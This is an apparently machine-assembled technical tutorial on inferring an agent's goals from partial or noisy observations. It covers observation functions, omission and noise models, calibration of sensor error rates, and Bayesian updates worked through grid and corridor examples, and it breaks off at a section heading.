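# Inferring an agent's goals from noisy, partial observations

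## The agent, the observer and the two observation functions

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching how it behaves. An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. The observer is an outside party who receives information about the agent's behaviour and draws conclusions from it. This information is seldom complete and accurate. A pedestrian disappears behind a parked van, a hospital database omits a measurement that the doctor saw, or a microphone picks up the sound of a robot's motors but not its position. Any conclusion about the agent's goals then depends on both how the agent behaves and how the record lost or distorted that behaviour, and a formal model has to represent the two separately.

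### An agent in a grid

An agent stands in an eleven-by-eleven grid with some walls and four coloured objects. At each time step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, and the episode ends when it reaches an object and consumes it. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict what agents in grids like this one would do next.

A *state* describes the whole scene at one moment, meaning the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, add the usual assumption that the state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one, so the past adds no information once the present is known (the Markov assumption). An *action* is what the agent does in a state, and the *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after each action. In the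 grid the transitions are certain, since a step to the right always lands one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way. Transitions can also be uncertain, as in the paper's running example, where a robot delivers mail in an office and new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot does.

The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, written as a probability for each action in each state. A *reward function* represents what the agent cares about by assigning a number to each state or state-action pair. In one of the 2018 experiments, each agent had its own reward, between 0 and 1, for each of the four objects, and it lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. At 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. Often the observer doesn't need the full reward function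 and only wants to know which of a short list of outcomes, called *goals*, the agent is after, such as the blue object or the pink one.

The states and actions that actually occurred, in order, make up the *trajectory*. What the observer receives of it, after any hiding, blurring and error, is the *trace*. Given a goal and a policy that serves it, one can calculate how probable any particular trace is. The observer has to go the other way, and Bayes' rule does this in one line:

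$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{trace})}$$

Here P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to one.

### The setup of *Machine Theory of Mind*

Most formal treatments of decision-making under uncertainty bundle the reward, the discount factor and the agent's senses into the description of the problem. The standard bundle is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the "partially observable" meaning that the agent may not see the whole state. Rabinowitz and colleagues took the bundle apart. For them an environment has only three components,

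$$\mathcal{M}_j = (S_j, A_j, T_j),$$

the possible states, the possible actions and the transition probabilities. Everything else belongs to the agent:

$$\mathcal{A}_i = (\Omega_i, \omega_i, R_i, \gamma_i, \pi_i).$$

The function $\omega_i$ maps the true state to what agent $i$ sees of it, an element of $\Omega_i$. The agent's reward function is $R_i$, its discount factor is $\gamma_i$ and its policy is $\pi_i$. This rearrangement suits the observer's problem because it lists together everything that can differ between two agents in the same grid, such as which objects they want and how far they see. The policy need not be a good one, and it can depend on the agent's memory as well as its current view.

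The observer then gets two functions of its own. The state-observation function turns true states into observed states, and the action-observation function turns true actions into observed actions:

$$\omega^{(obs)}: S \to \Omega^{(obs)}, \qquad \alpha^{(obs)}: A \to A^{(obs)}.$$

For a trajectory of pairs $(s_t, a_t)$, the trace is the sequence of pairs $(\omega^{(obs)}(s_t),\ \alpha^{(obs)}(a_t))$. The observer has no access to the agent's reward function, policy or identity, and can infer them, if at all, only from the trace.

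Suppose a camera over the grid records only the agent's column, and a motion detector registers only "moved" or "stayed". The agent starts in row 3, column 4, in an open part of the grid, and goes right, then up, then up again. The trace is (column 4, moved), (column 5, moved), (column 5, moved). The change of column shows that the first move was to the right, which the motion detector alone could not show. The second move was up or down. The third could have been in any direction, because the trace ends before the agent's next column is recorded. The two functions therefore have to be judged together, because a good view of states can make up for a poor view of actions.

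Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the observations as "potentially partial and/or noisy". An ordinary function always gives the same output for the same input, so it can hide or blur a state but cannot misreport it at random. For the noisy case, each observation function therefore has to be a random rule, with a probability for each possible output.

### The agent's view and the observer's view

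The setup now contains two views of the state, the agent's $\omega_i$ and the observer's $\omega^{(obs)}$. The agent's view affects what it does, since its policy can only use what it sees and remembers, while the observer's view affects only the evidence. A better camera would therefore leave the trajectory unchanged, provided that the agent is not reacting to being watched. Anschel and Keren (2026) list this condition, which they call the "keyhole" setting, as the first assumption of *WoRD*, a method for recognising where pedestrians, vehicles and robots are heading.

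Either the agent or the observer can have the poorer view. The mail robot of Boutilier and colleagues checks the mailbox with a sensor that misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. An onlooker who can see into the box will sometimes watch the robot turn away from a full one because the sensor missed the mail. This does not show that the robot does not want the mail. Most of the agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues studied also saw less than the observer, which saw everything. Some saw only a five-by-five window of cells around themselves, and others saw none of the grid. An observer of such agents has to allow for their beliefs being out of date or false.

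In the reverse case, the agent sees something the observer doesn't. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and Treatment B is best for those with high blood pressure. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the measurement. An analyst who infers a reward function from the recorded decisions may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. The decisions are equally consistent with every doctor choosing correctly using information the analyst lacks, so they can't show which explanation is right. Benac and colleagues chose to trust the doctors, but acknowledge that someone with more faith in the data collection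 might decide otherwise.

The agent and the observer can also both have incomplete information. *Inverse rational control*, a method for fitting models to animals and people who act on uncertain beliefs, assumes that the observer can measure states and actions but not the agent's beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), the observer may have access to all, some or none of the agent's sensory input.

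The literature uses "partial observability" for all of these, which causes some confusion. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* that the phrase has different meanings in goal recognition and in POMDPs. Benac and colleagues reserve "partial observations" for parts of the state that neither the decision-maker nor the researcher sees. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) covers the learner's partial view of the expert and the expert's partial view of the world under separate headings, which is probably the safest practice.

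### Who tested a degraded view

In their 2018 paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues defined the two observer functions but set both to the identity, which returns its input unchanged, in every experiment. The trace was therefore always an exact copy of whatever part of the trajectory the observer received. Their discussion lists limits on the observer's own view among the things they did not try. They came closest in an experiment where the network received only one state and one action from each of up to ten past episodes. This drastic loss of data could be called occlusion, the complete hiding of part of a trajectory, but each pair the network did receive was accurate and complete.

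Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up called *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, used a grid with keys and doors and, in one condition, hid some of the obstacles from the observer. With training on a mixed population, the 2018 network's accuracy in predicting the next action of agents that search by guessing where an object might be fell from 59.55% to 54.13%. Its accuracy on the agent's current intention fell only slightly, from 75.92% to 74.71%. The experiment tested one kind of hiding in one small world, and the observer could still see every action, so it provides little evidence about noise. Formal work has also made little progress. Nguyen and colleagues' problem statement assumes that the observer has the trajectory. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, writes of the environment "as observed by the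 Observer" and does not split that view into states and actions.

Two other research traditions took degraded views much more seriously. One is goal recognition, which starts from a list of candidate goals and asks which of them best explains the observed behaviour. Missing observations are routine in this field: *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) makes them part of its formal model. In the version that Gusmão and colleagues use, the observer knows the initial state and then receives some of the agent's actions, in the right order and without errors, but never sees a later state. Anschel and Keren have almost the mirror image. Their observer receives a noisy measurement at each step,

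$$z_k = h(x_k) + \eta_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the agent's true position, velocity and heading, $h$ picks out what the sensor measures and $\eta_k$ is random error, and no separate report of actions. In the 2018 vocabulary, Gusmão and colleagues degrade the action-observation function and switch the state-observation function off, while Anschel and Keren do the opposite. The fit is not perfect. When an action goes missing in the setup of Gusmão and colleagues, no blank marks the place, so the observer does not know where the gaps are. A function applied to each action in turn would at least leave a blank.

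The other tradition is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes some methods for demonstrations with hidden steps and others for learners whose observations of each state are noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) studies a learner trying to slip past a patrolling robot. The learner can see only part of the patrol route, so it also listens to the robot's movements and treats the robot's states and actions as hidden data to estimate from the sound. Work on hidden steps and on noise stayed largely separate for some time. As late as 2021, *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* claimed to present the first inverse reinforcement learning method to handle both in the same trajectories, and tested it on a robot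 learning to sort onions.

### An agent in a corridor

A much smaller world than the grid is enough for the arithmetic. An agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor whose cell numbers increase from left to right. It wants to reach either the far left end (goal L) or the far right end (goal R), and the observer gives each goal a prior probability of 1/2. At every step the agent moves one cell, towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The corridor is long enough that the agent never reaches an end while the observer is watching.

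The agent knows its position and its goal. The observer knows the starting cell and all the probabilities, but the state-observation function returns nothing after the start, so the observer cannot see the agent's later positions. The action-observation function reports each step as "left" or "right", and each report is independently reversed with probability 0.2.

Suppose the agent's goal is R and the first four steps go like this:

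| Step | Cell before the step | True step | Reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | right |
| 2 | 1 | right | left |
| 3 | 2 | left | left |
| 4 | 1 | right | right |

The two middle columns are the trajectory, and the last column is the trace. An observer who simply added up the reports would put the agent back at cell 0, but it is at cell 2.

Steps 2 and 3 look identical in the trace but have different causes. At step 2 the agent took a sensible action, but the report was wrong. At step 3 the agent stepped away from its goal, and the report was correct. The 0.1 is part of the agent's policy and makes the agent *noisily rational*, meaning that it usually, but not always, takes the action that best serves its goal. The 0.2 is part of the observer's view.

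An agent heading for R takes these four true steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729. Given those steps, the observer receives these four reports with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.1024. But the observer never sees the true steps, and any of the sixteen possible four-step sequences could have produced the same reports, whichever end the agent was heading for.

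## Specifying what the observer sees

In the corridor, the observer sees no positions after the start, and the sensor reverses each report of a step with probability 0.2. Most real settings require more detail. The modeler has to decide which variables the observer sees, at what resolution, with what errors and at what times, and whether the observer can tell that something is missing. These choices affect the posterior through P(trace | goal), so a mistake in them distorts the conclusion even when the model of the agent is correct.

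### Visible variables and their resolution

The simplest loss of detail is merging, where several states produce the same observation. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) defines the group of states behind an observation $o$ as

$$obs^{-1}(o) = \{s : obs(s) = o\},$$

and the states in one group are indistinguishable. In the corridor, a lamp that shows only whether the agent is left of the start, at the start or right of it merges all the positive cells into one group and all the negative cells into another. Dropping a coordinate, as the camera over the grid did with $f(\text{row}, \text{column}) = \text{column}$, is a special case. So is the occlusion of a set of places $H$, where

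$$f(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \notin H \\ \varnothing & \text{if } s \in H \end{cases}$$

and $\varnothing$ stands for a blank. A screen across cells 3 to 5 of the corridor gives the same blank for all three cells.

An observer who sees an agent's actions can sometimes distinguish states that otherwise look the same. *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) requires states with the same observation to allow the same actions, because an agent that knows its available actions could otherwise tell the states apart. Similarly, if the agent cannot step left from the leftmost cell, an outside observer who gets an accurate report of "left" can rule out that cell as the agent's position before the step, however coarse the observer's view of positions is.

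The reverse also works, and an observer who sees only states can often deduce the actions. The candidates for the action between two successive states are

$$\{a : T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a) > 0\},$$

where $T$ is the transition function. A move from cell 3 to cell 4 of the corridor leaves only "right". In the grid, an agent that hasn't moved may have stayed put or walked into a wall, and this matters to anyone estimating its rewards, because walking into a wall costs it more. Uncertain transitions widen the set further. The office robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* might fail to move on 10% of its attempts, so a stationary robot may have been trying to leave.

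Some observations are only partly seen. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera (2020), in *Partial-Order, Partially-Seen Observations of Fluents or Actions for Plan Recognition as Planning*, give the example of a break-in at a museum. Cameras record the culprit pocketing either cash or the key to a chest from the manager's drawer, then running into a room without cameras. A detective later finds the window of that room open and the chest unlocked and empty. The paper represents the theft from the drawer as an *option group*, a set of possible observations of which at least one must fit the culprit's plan. The detective's findings go into an *unordered group*, since nobody knows whether the culprit opened the window or the chest first. Nelson and Cardona-Rivera sketch a proof that discarding such evidence never shortens the list of goals that fit.

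### Errors

A swapped action is a false report in place of a true one, so the trace stays the same length as the trajectory. In the corridor, $\alpha^{(obs)}(\text{left} \mid \text{right}) = \alpha^{(obs)}(\text{right} \mid \text{left}) = 0.2$. An inserted action is an extra report that matches no real step. It turns the single action $a$ into the sequence $\langle a, a' \rangle$, which makes the trace longer than the trajectory. For example, a passing trolley might cause the corridor's sensor to log a "left" between two real steps.

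Models of numerical measurements usually assume additive noise, $z = h(x) + \eta$, as in the work of Anschel and Keren. A range-finder at the end of the corridor might return the agent's cell number plus a normally distributed error. The larger the error tends to be, the less the observer learns from a reading. Suppose the range-finder reads 1 after the first step, when the agent must be at 1 or −1. With a standard deviation of one cell, the reading raises the probability of goal R from 0.5 to 0.80. With a standard deviation of two cells, the same reading raises it only to 0.60.

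Modeling errors like these requires the probability of each report, not just a list of possible reports. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) uses a sensor model $O(s,a)$ that gives the set of observations that can occur in state $s$ when $a$ was the last action. In the corridor, "left" and "right" are both possible reports after either step, so the two sets are identical and a report rules out neither step. All the information about which step was taken is in the probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

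In goal recognition, "noisy" has several meanings. Gusmão and colleagues use it for sequences in which incorrect actions replace real ones. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines a noisy sequence as an accurate one with at least one added action that is not in the agent's plan. It also includes an assumed maximum noise level, ε, in the task definition, with ε = 0 as the ordinary case. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* covers both swaps and insertions with an *action projection function*, which maps each action to a sequence of zero or more actions. Observations are missing if some action maps to the empty sequence, and noisy if some action maps to a sequence containing a different action.

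Under Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition, a spurious "left" would not count as noise once the agent in the corridor has stepped both ways, because no action then lies outside its plan. The definition suits domains with hundreds of distinct actions much better than domains with two.

### Times and gaps

Under random omission, the observer receives a blank with some probability $q$ and the true observation otherwise, so $O(\varnothing \mid s,a) = q$. A sensor can also report on a schedule. Suppose the observer sees the corridor agent's position only at every second step, and the agent is at cell 0 in two consecutive sightings. The agent went either right and back or left and back. These two routes have a combined probability of 0.18 under each goal, so the second sighting does not change the observer's beliefs about the goal.

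Models also differ in how they treat time. Anschel and Keren assume that every measurement arrives with a known timestamp. Shahryari and Doshi's learner receives a continuous-time signal, whereas the related work they cite assumed observations at discrete times and left actions out of the observation model. In *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), the observer receives the whole list of observations after the agent has finished. Kulkarni and colleagues also mention an attack that recovers passwords from the intervals between keystrokes. A model that recorded only the number of keystrokes would lose this timing information.

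Whether the observer knows about gaps in its observations is a separate choice. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* assumes that the observer knows, on the grounds that occluded portions are easy to detect. This assumption is reasonable for a camera that keeps running while someone blocks its view.

In classical goal recognition, "partial observability" usually means that some actions are missing from the observations, with nothing to mark the gaps. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) gives the example of the plan a, b, c, d, e, a. This plan fits the observations b, d, a and also a, c, a, but it doesn't fit b, d, c, because no c comes after the d. Formally, a plan fits if there is an increasing function $f$ that matches the $j$-th observation to an action in the plan, so that $a_{f(j)} = o_j$. The observer knows the initial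 state and the effect of every action, so recovering the missing actions would also give it every state. In a POMDP, the state can stay hidden even from an observer who knows every action.

An observer may also need to know when the agent has finished, since a long period without observations could otherwise mean either that observations are missing or that the agent is done. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) assumes that the observer always knows whether the agent has reached a terminal state, though not necessarily which one.

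### Separate and joint functions

If the two observer functions of Rabinowitz and colleagues become random rules that err independently of each other, the probability of seeing $x$ for the state and $y$ for the action is a product:

$$P(x, y \mid s, a) = \omega^{(obs)}(x \mid s)\;\alpha^{(obs)}(y \mid a).$$

Many ordinary sensors don't fit this form. Suppose the corridor's sensor reports every step that begins at cell 0 or further left, and no step that begins at cell 1 or beyond. It then reports a right-step from cell 0 with probability 1 and from cell 1 with probability 0. But $\alpha^{(obs)}$ has to give both the same probability, because it takes only the action as input. The model needs a joint function, $O(o \mid s, a)$, which can give each combination of state and action its own probabilities.

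The product form can also fail when neither view depends on the other variable. Suppose a faulty power supply shuts off the position camera and the step sensor at the same time on 10% of steps. Each is blank on 10% of steps, so the product form implies that both are blank on 1% of steps instead of the true 10%. A joint function can represent this shared failure.

A joint function is more general, but it needs more probability distributions. The eleven-by-eleven grid has up to 121 states, counting only the agent's position, and five actions. Separate functions for states and actions need 126 distributions in total, while a joint function needs 605. A modeller can make the observation function depend only on the state by redefining the state to include the last action, but this multiplies the number of states, so it does not avoid the extra distributions.

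Authors differ on whether an observation should depend on the state before an action or the state after it. Kulkarni and colleagues determine a single observation from the action and the state it leads to. In their example, a robot stacks blocks while sensors on the table and the gripper show whether it is holding a block and whether the block was on the table. The observer can tell which type of action took place but not which blocks it involved. Lepers and colleagues use the same two inputs but assign a probability to each possible observation. If a screen hides a corridor from cell 1 onwards, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 begins in view and ends out of view, so a specification has to state which of the two cells determines the observation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* avoids this problem by allowing the observation to depend on both states.

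| Source | Rule | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | $\omega^{(obs)}(s),\ \alpha^{(obs)}(a)$ | one output per state and one per action |
| *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* | $ap(a)$ | a sequence of zero or more actions |
| *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* | $O(s, a)$ | a set of possible observations |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $O(a, s')$ | one observation, from the action and the state reached |
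| Lepers and colleagues | $O(a, s', o)$ | a probability, from the action and the state reached |
| *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* | $O_l(s, a, o)$ | a probability, from the state and action at one step |
| *Decision-Theoretic Planning* | $\Pr(o \mid s, a, s')$ | a probability, from the action and the states on both sides of it |
| Anschel and Keren | $z = h(x) + \eta$ | a measurement with random error |

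### When silence is evidence

Let $q(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ goes unreported, and let $\pi_g(a)$ be the probability that an agent with goal $g$ takes it. An observer who knows that a step took place, and receives no report of it, should update as follows:

$$P(g \mid \varnothing) \propto P(g) \sum_a \pi_g(a)\, q(a).$$

Suppose the corridor's sensor no longer reverses steps but fails to report half of all right-steps, while still reporting every left-step. An unreported first step has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the goal is R and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if the goal is L, so the probability of R rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. An explicit report of "right" would have given the same result, because only right-steps can go unreported. If the sensor instead missed every kind of step equally often, $q$ would be the same for both goals and would cancel, leaving the probability of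 R at 0.5.

The observer also has to know how many steps the agent took. Suppose the agent takes three steps and the trace contains a single "left". An observer with a clock knows that the other two steps were to the right, and gives R a probability of 0.9. An observer who takes the trace to be complete concludes that the agent took one step, to the left, and gives R a probability of 0.1. An observer who knows that the sensor loses reports, but has no clock, needs a prior over the number of steps before it can assign R a probability.

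How much a negative report reveals can depend on where the agent is as well as what it does. The mail sensor in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* works only in the mailroom and reports "no mail" everywhere else. If the prior probability of mail is 0.5, a "no mail" report lowers it to about 0.08 in the mailroom and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* implicitly assumes that occlusion itself carries no evidence. Its formula sums over every observation that could have filled an occluded step, and those probabilities add up to 1 whatever the agent did. This assumption is right if a co-worker happens to walk in front of the camera, but wrong for a fixed screen. If a screen hides every cell to the right of the start and the agent vanishes at its first step, it must have gone right, and R should have a probability of 0.9. Summing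 over all the possible observations would leave that probability at 0.5.

Goal-recognition benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of sensors that miss some kinds of action more than others. The one that Gusmão and colleagues used keeps each action of the full plan at random with the same probability, so good results on it provide little evidence about how well a method would work with such a sensor.

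Omissions that depend on the action need not be harmful if the observer knows the rule behind them. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* gives the example of a robot arm that stacks lettered blocks. The sensor never reports taking one block off another ("unstack"), and it follows every report of "stack" with a false report of "unstack". By the paper's definitions, these observations are both missing and noisy. But the observer can delete every "unstack" in the trace, since all of them are false. And if the sensor reports that the arm put down block D but never reported it picking D up from the table, the arm must have taken D off another block, and the known initial state shows which one. In the paper's six-action example, the observer can recover the whole plan.

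### Estimating error rates

The observation model is often taken as given. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* assumes that the learner knows it, Anschel and Keren assume a known and constant noise covariance, and Meneguzzi and colleagues treat ε as an assumption. In practice someone has to supply the numbers, and the direct way is a calibration run. The modeller sends the agent, or a stand-in for it, along a known trajectory and compares the reports with what really happened. If $n$ right-steps produce $k$ false reports, the estimated error rate for right-steps is $k/n$, with a standard error of about

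$$\sqrt{\frac{(k/n)(1 - k/n)}{n}}.$$

For a true rate of 0.2, a hundred steps give a standard error of about 0.04 and four hundred give 0.02.

The trajectory has to be known because ordinary reports mix the agent's errors with the sensor's. In the original corridor, when the agent is heading for R, the sensor reports "right" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability is the same if the agent steps the wrong way 20% of the time and the sensor errs 10% of the time.

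The modeller should also estimate a separate rate for each action, and for each place if the sensor's performance varies across places. For example, if the modeller tests the sensor that loses half of all right-steps on 200 steps each way, about 100 of the 400 reports will be missing, a pooled omission rate of 25%. An observer who applied this rate to both actions would treat a missing report as uninformative, when it should raise the probability of R to 0.9.

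An estimated error rate of exactly zero is risky because it can make the model permanently reject a goal because of a single freak report. If the sensor misses none of the 200 left-steps, the data are still compatible with a true omission rate of up to about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Using 1.5% instead of zero hardly changes the effect of a silent step, which then raises R to 0.88 instead of 0.9.

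### Signs of a wrong specification

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a trace that is impossible under every goal. Suppose observed positions are supposed to be exact, and the corridor agent appears at cell 2 and then, one step later, at cell 5. No goal can explain that jump, so either the sensor is inaccurate, the clock has skipped, or the agent can do things the model doesn't allow.

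Comparing the frequencies of reports with the model's predictions is a weaker test, but it applies more often. With the original error rates, about 74% of reports should point one way under either goal. If a thousand reports split 600 to 400, the larger share is about ten standard deviations below the prediction. The split shows that the model is wrong, but not whether the error is in the sensor's error rate or the agent's policy. A new calibration run can distinguish between the two.

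It also helps to check whether errors come in clusters. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* assumes that observations at different steps are independent given the true states and actions. But if the camera of its onion-sorting robot mistakes a blemished onion for a sound one, it may well make the same mistake in the next frame. Ten such frames would then count as ten separate pieces of evidence, though together they are worth little more than one. The modeller can detect clustering in a calibration run by comparing the error rate just after an error with the rate just after a correct report.

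Averages can also hide a wrong specification. Suppose the sensor misses half of all right-steps and no left-steps, but the observer believes it misses a quarter of all steps, whatever their direction. If equal numbers of agents head each way, the sensor will miss a quarter of all steps across the population, as the observer expects. The mistake shows up only when agents are examined separately, because the sensor misses about 45% of the steps of agents heading right and about 5% of the steps of those heading left.

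## Calculating the probability of each goal

The trace from the corridor, "right", "left", "left", "right", could have come from any of sixteen sequences of true steps. To find how probable these reports are if the goal is R, the observer can multiply, for each sequence, the probability that the agent would take those steps by the probability that the sensor would then give these reports, and add up the sixteen results. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of steps. In the eleven-by-eleven grid, ten steps with five possible actions at each step give almost ten million sequences for every goal. Many of those sequences end in the same cell, and the observer doesn't need to distinguish them from then on, so the exact calculation keeps one number per state instead of a list of paths.

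### The update

For each goal $g$ and each state $s$, the observer keeps a weight $w(s, g)$. This is the joint probability that the agent has goal $g$, that it has produced the trace so far, and that it is now in state $s$. At the start, the weight is the prior probability of the goal times the probability of starting in that state. When an observation $o$ arrives, the weights become

$$w'(s', g) = \sum_{s}\sum_{a} w(s, g)\;\pi_g(a \mid s)\;O(o \mid s, a)\;T(s' \mid s, a).$$

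Each product describes one way of arriving in $s'$. The agent was in state $s$ (the old weight), it chose action $a$ there (the policy $\pi_g$), the observer received $o$ as a result (the observation function $O$), and the action led to $s'$ (the transition function $T$). The sum merges all the histories that end in $s'$. To get the posterior, the observer adds up the weights for each goal and divides by the total:

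$$P(g \mid o_1, \dots, o_t) = \frac{\sum_s w(s, g)}{\sum_{g'} \sum_s w(s, g')}.$$

The observation and transition functions are the same for every goal, so only differences between the policies provide evidence about the goal. If two goals lead to the same policy, no trace can distinguish them, even with a perfect sensor.

Merging histories is correct only if the current state includes everything that affects what happens next. This requirement is not met when the agent remembers where it has already looked or when the sensor's errors come in clusters. The modeller can fix this by adding the agent's memory or the sensor's condition to the state, but this increases the number of states.

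The update is a version of the standard calculation for a *hidden Markov model*, a process whose state the observer knows only through noisy observations. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2011) describes the general procedure, which is to project the current beliefs forward one time step and then condition them on the new observation. The formula used here combines these two steps.

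At worst, one update takes $|G| \times |S|^2 \times |A|$ products, for $|G|$ goals, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. If each action always has the same result in a given state, the number falls to $|G| \times |S| \times |A|$. For the grid, with four goals, 121 positions and five actions, that is 2,420 products at every step, however long the trace. The weights shrink with every observation, and after a long trace a computer will round them to zero. Dividing them all by their total after each step prevents this and leaves the posterior unchanged.

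### Reports without positions

In the corridor, an agent heading for R produces a "right" report with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, as before. For an agent heading for L, the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. With equal priors, one "right" report therefore gives R a probability of 0.74. After a second "right", the weights are as follows:

| Cell | Weight for goal R | Weight for goal L |
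|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2592 | 0.0032 |
| 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| −2 | 0.0002 | 0.0162 |
| Total | 0.2738 | 0.0338 |

The probability of R is now 0.2738 / (0.2738 + 0.0338), or about 0.89. Cell 2 has about 85% of the total weight in the same table, so the observer should believe the agent is there with a probability of about 0.85.

The calculation is simpler in this corridor because the agent and the sensor behave the same way in every cell. Each "right" report multiplies the odds of R against L by 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85, and each "left" report divides them by the same number. The original trace has two reports each way, so it leaves R at 0.5. Under R, the path the agent took (right, right, left, right) accounts for about 20% of that trace's probability, and a path of four right-steps with two false reports accounts for about 45%. The observer doesn't have to choose between these paths.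 Choosing the most probable one would place the agent at cell 4, when it is actually at cell 2.

An accurate view of a single step to the right would multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Two noisy reports together multiply them by 8.1, so they provide slightly less evidence than one accurate view.

### Positions without reports

Suppose instead that the observer gets no reports and sees the agent's exact position once, after two steps. Until then, every observation is blank with probability 1, so $O = 1$ and the weights spread out along the corridor. If the goal is R, the agent is at cell 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and at cell −2 with probability 0.01. Two hidden paths lead back to cell 0, right then left and left then right. Each has probability 0.09, so the agent is at cell 0 with probability 0.18. For goal L, the probabilities of cells 2 and −2 are swapped.

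Seeing the agent at cell 2 rules out every other cell and gives R a probability of 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. Seeing it at cell 0 leaves the probability of R at 0.5, since the agent is equally likely to be there under either goal.

Adding the noisy reports would not improve either answer. At cell 2, the position already shows that both steps were to the right. At cell 0, the reports could help show which step came first, but neither goal makes one order more probable than the other.

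### The noisily rational policy

The corridor's 0.9 came with the example. In a larger world the observer needs a probability for every action in every state under every goal, and nobody can supply those by hand. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, a conference paper from 2006, derive them from the value of each action:

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s, a)\big).$$

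The action value $Q_g(s, a)$ is the expected value of the state that the action leads to, minus the cost of the action. In the paper's small grid worlds, the cost of a move is its length, standing still costs 1, and costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so a state has a higher value when the remaining cost of reaching the goal is lower.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses completely at random. As $\beta$ grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. Only differences in value matter. A step away from the goal in the corridor leaves the agent two cells further off than a step towards it would have done, so if every step costs 1 and the agent counts on walking straight from then on, the two values differ by 2. The probability of a step towards the goal is then $1/(1 + e^{-2\beta})$:

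| $\beta$ | Probability of a step towards the goal | Factor by which one clearly seen right-step multiplies the odds of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 55 |

So $\beta$ also sets how much the observer learns from each step. Its size means little by itself, because doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ gives the same behaviour. The $\beta$ needed to produce a given behaviour also depends on how the modeller defines value. Baker and colleagues account for the agent's future mistakes in the value of a state. An agent that is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cells per step on average, so it needs 1.25 steps per cell, and a $\beta$ of about 0.88 is then enough to make it right 90% of the time.

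Under this policy, what a movement shows about the agent's goal depends on what else the agent could have done. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of an agent walking around a wall towards lettered goals. When the wall was solid, the early part of the walk fitted goals A and B about equally well. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, people who saw the same walk rated B as less likely, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The formula gives the same result, because the gap raises the value of an action the agent did not take.

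To use this policy, the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem for every listed goal before observation begins. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) call that "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They also object to the form of the noise, arguing that people often go wrong because planning is hard rather than because they slip at random.

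### Bayesian inverse planning

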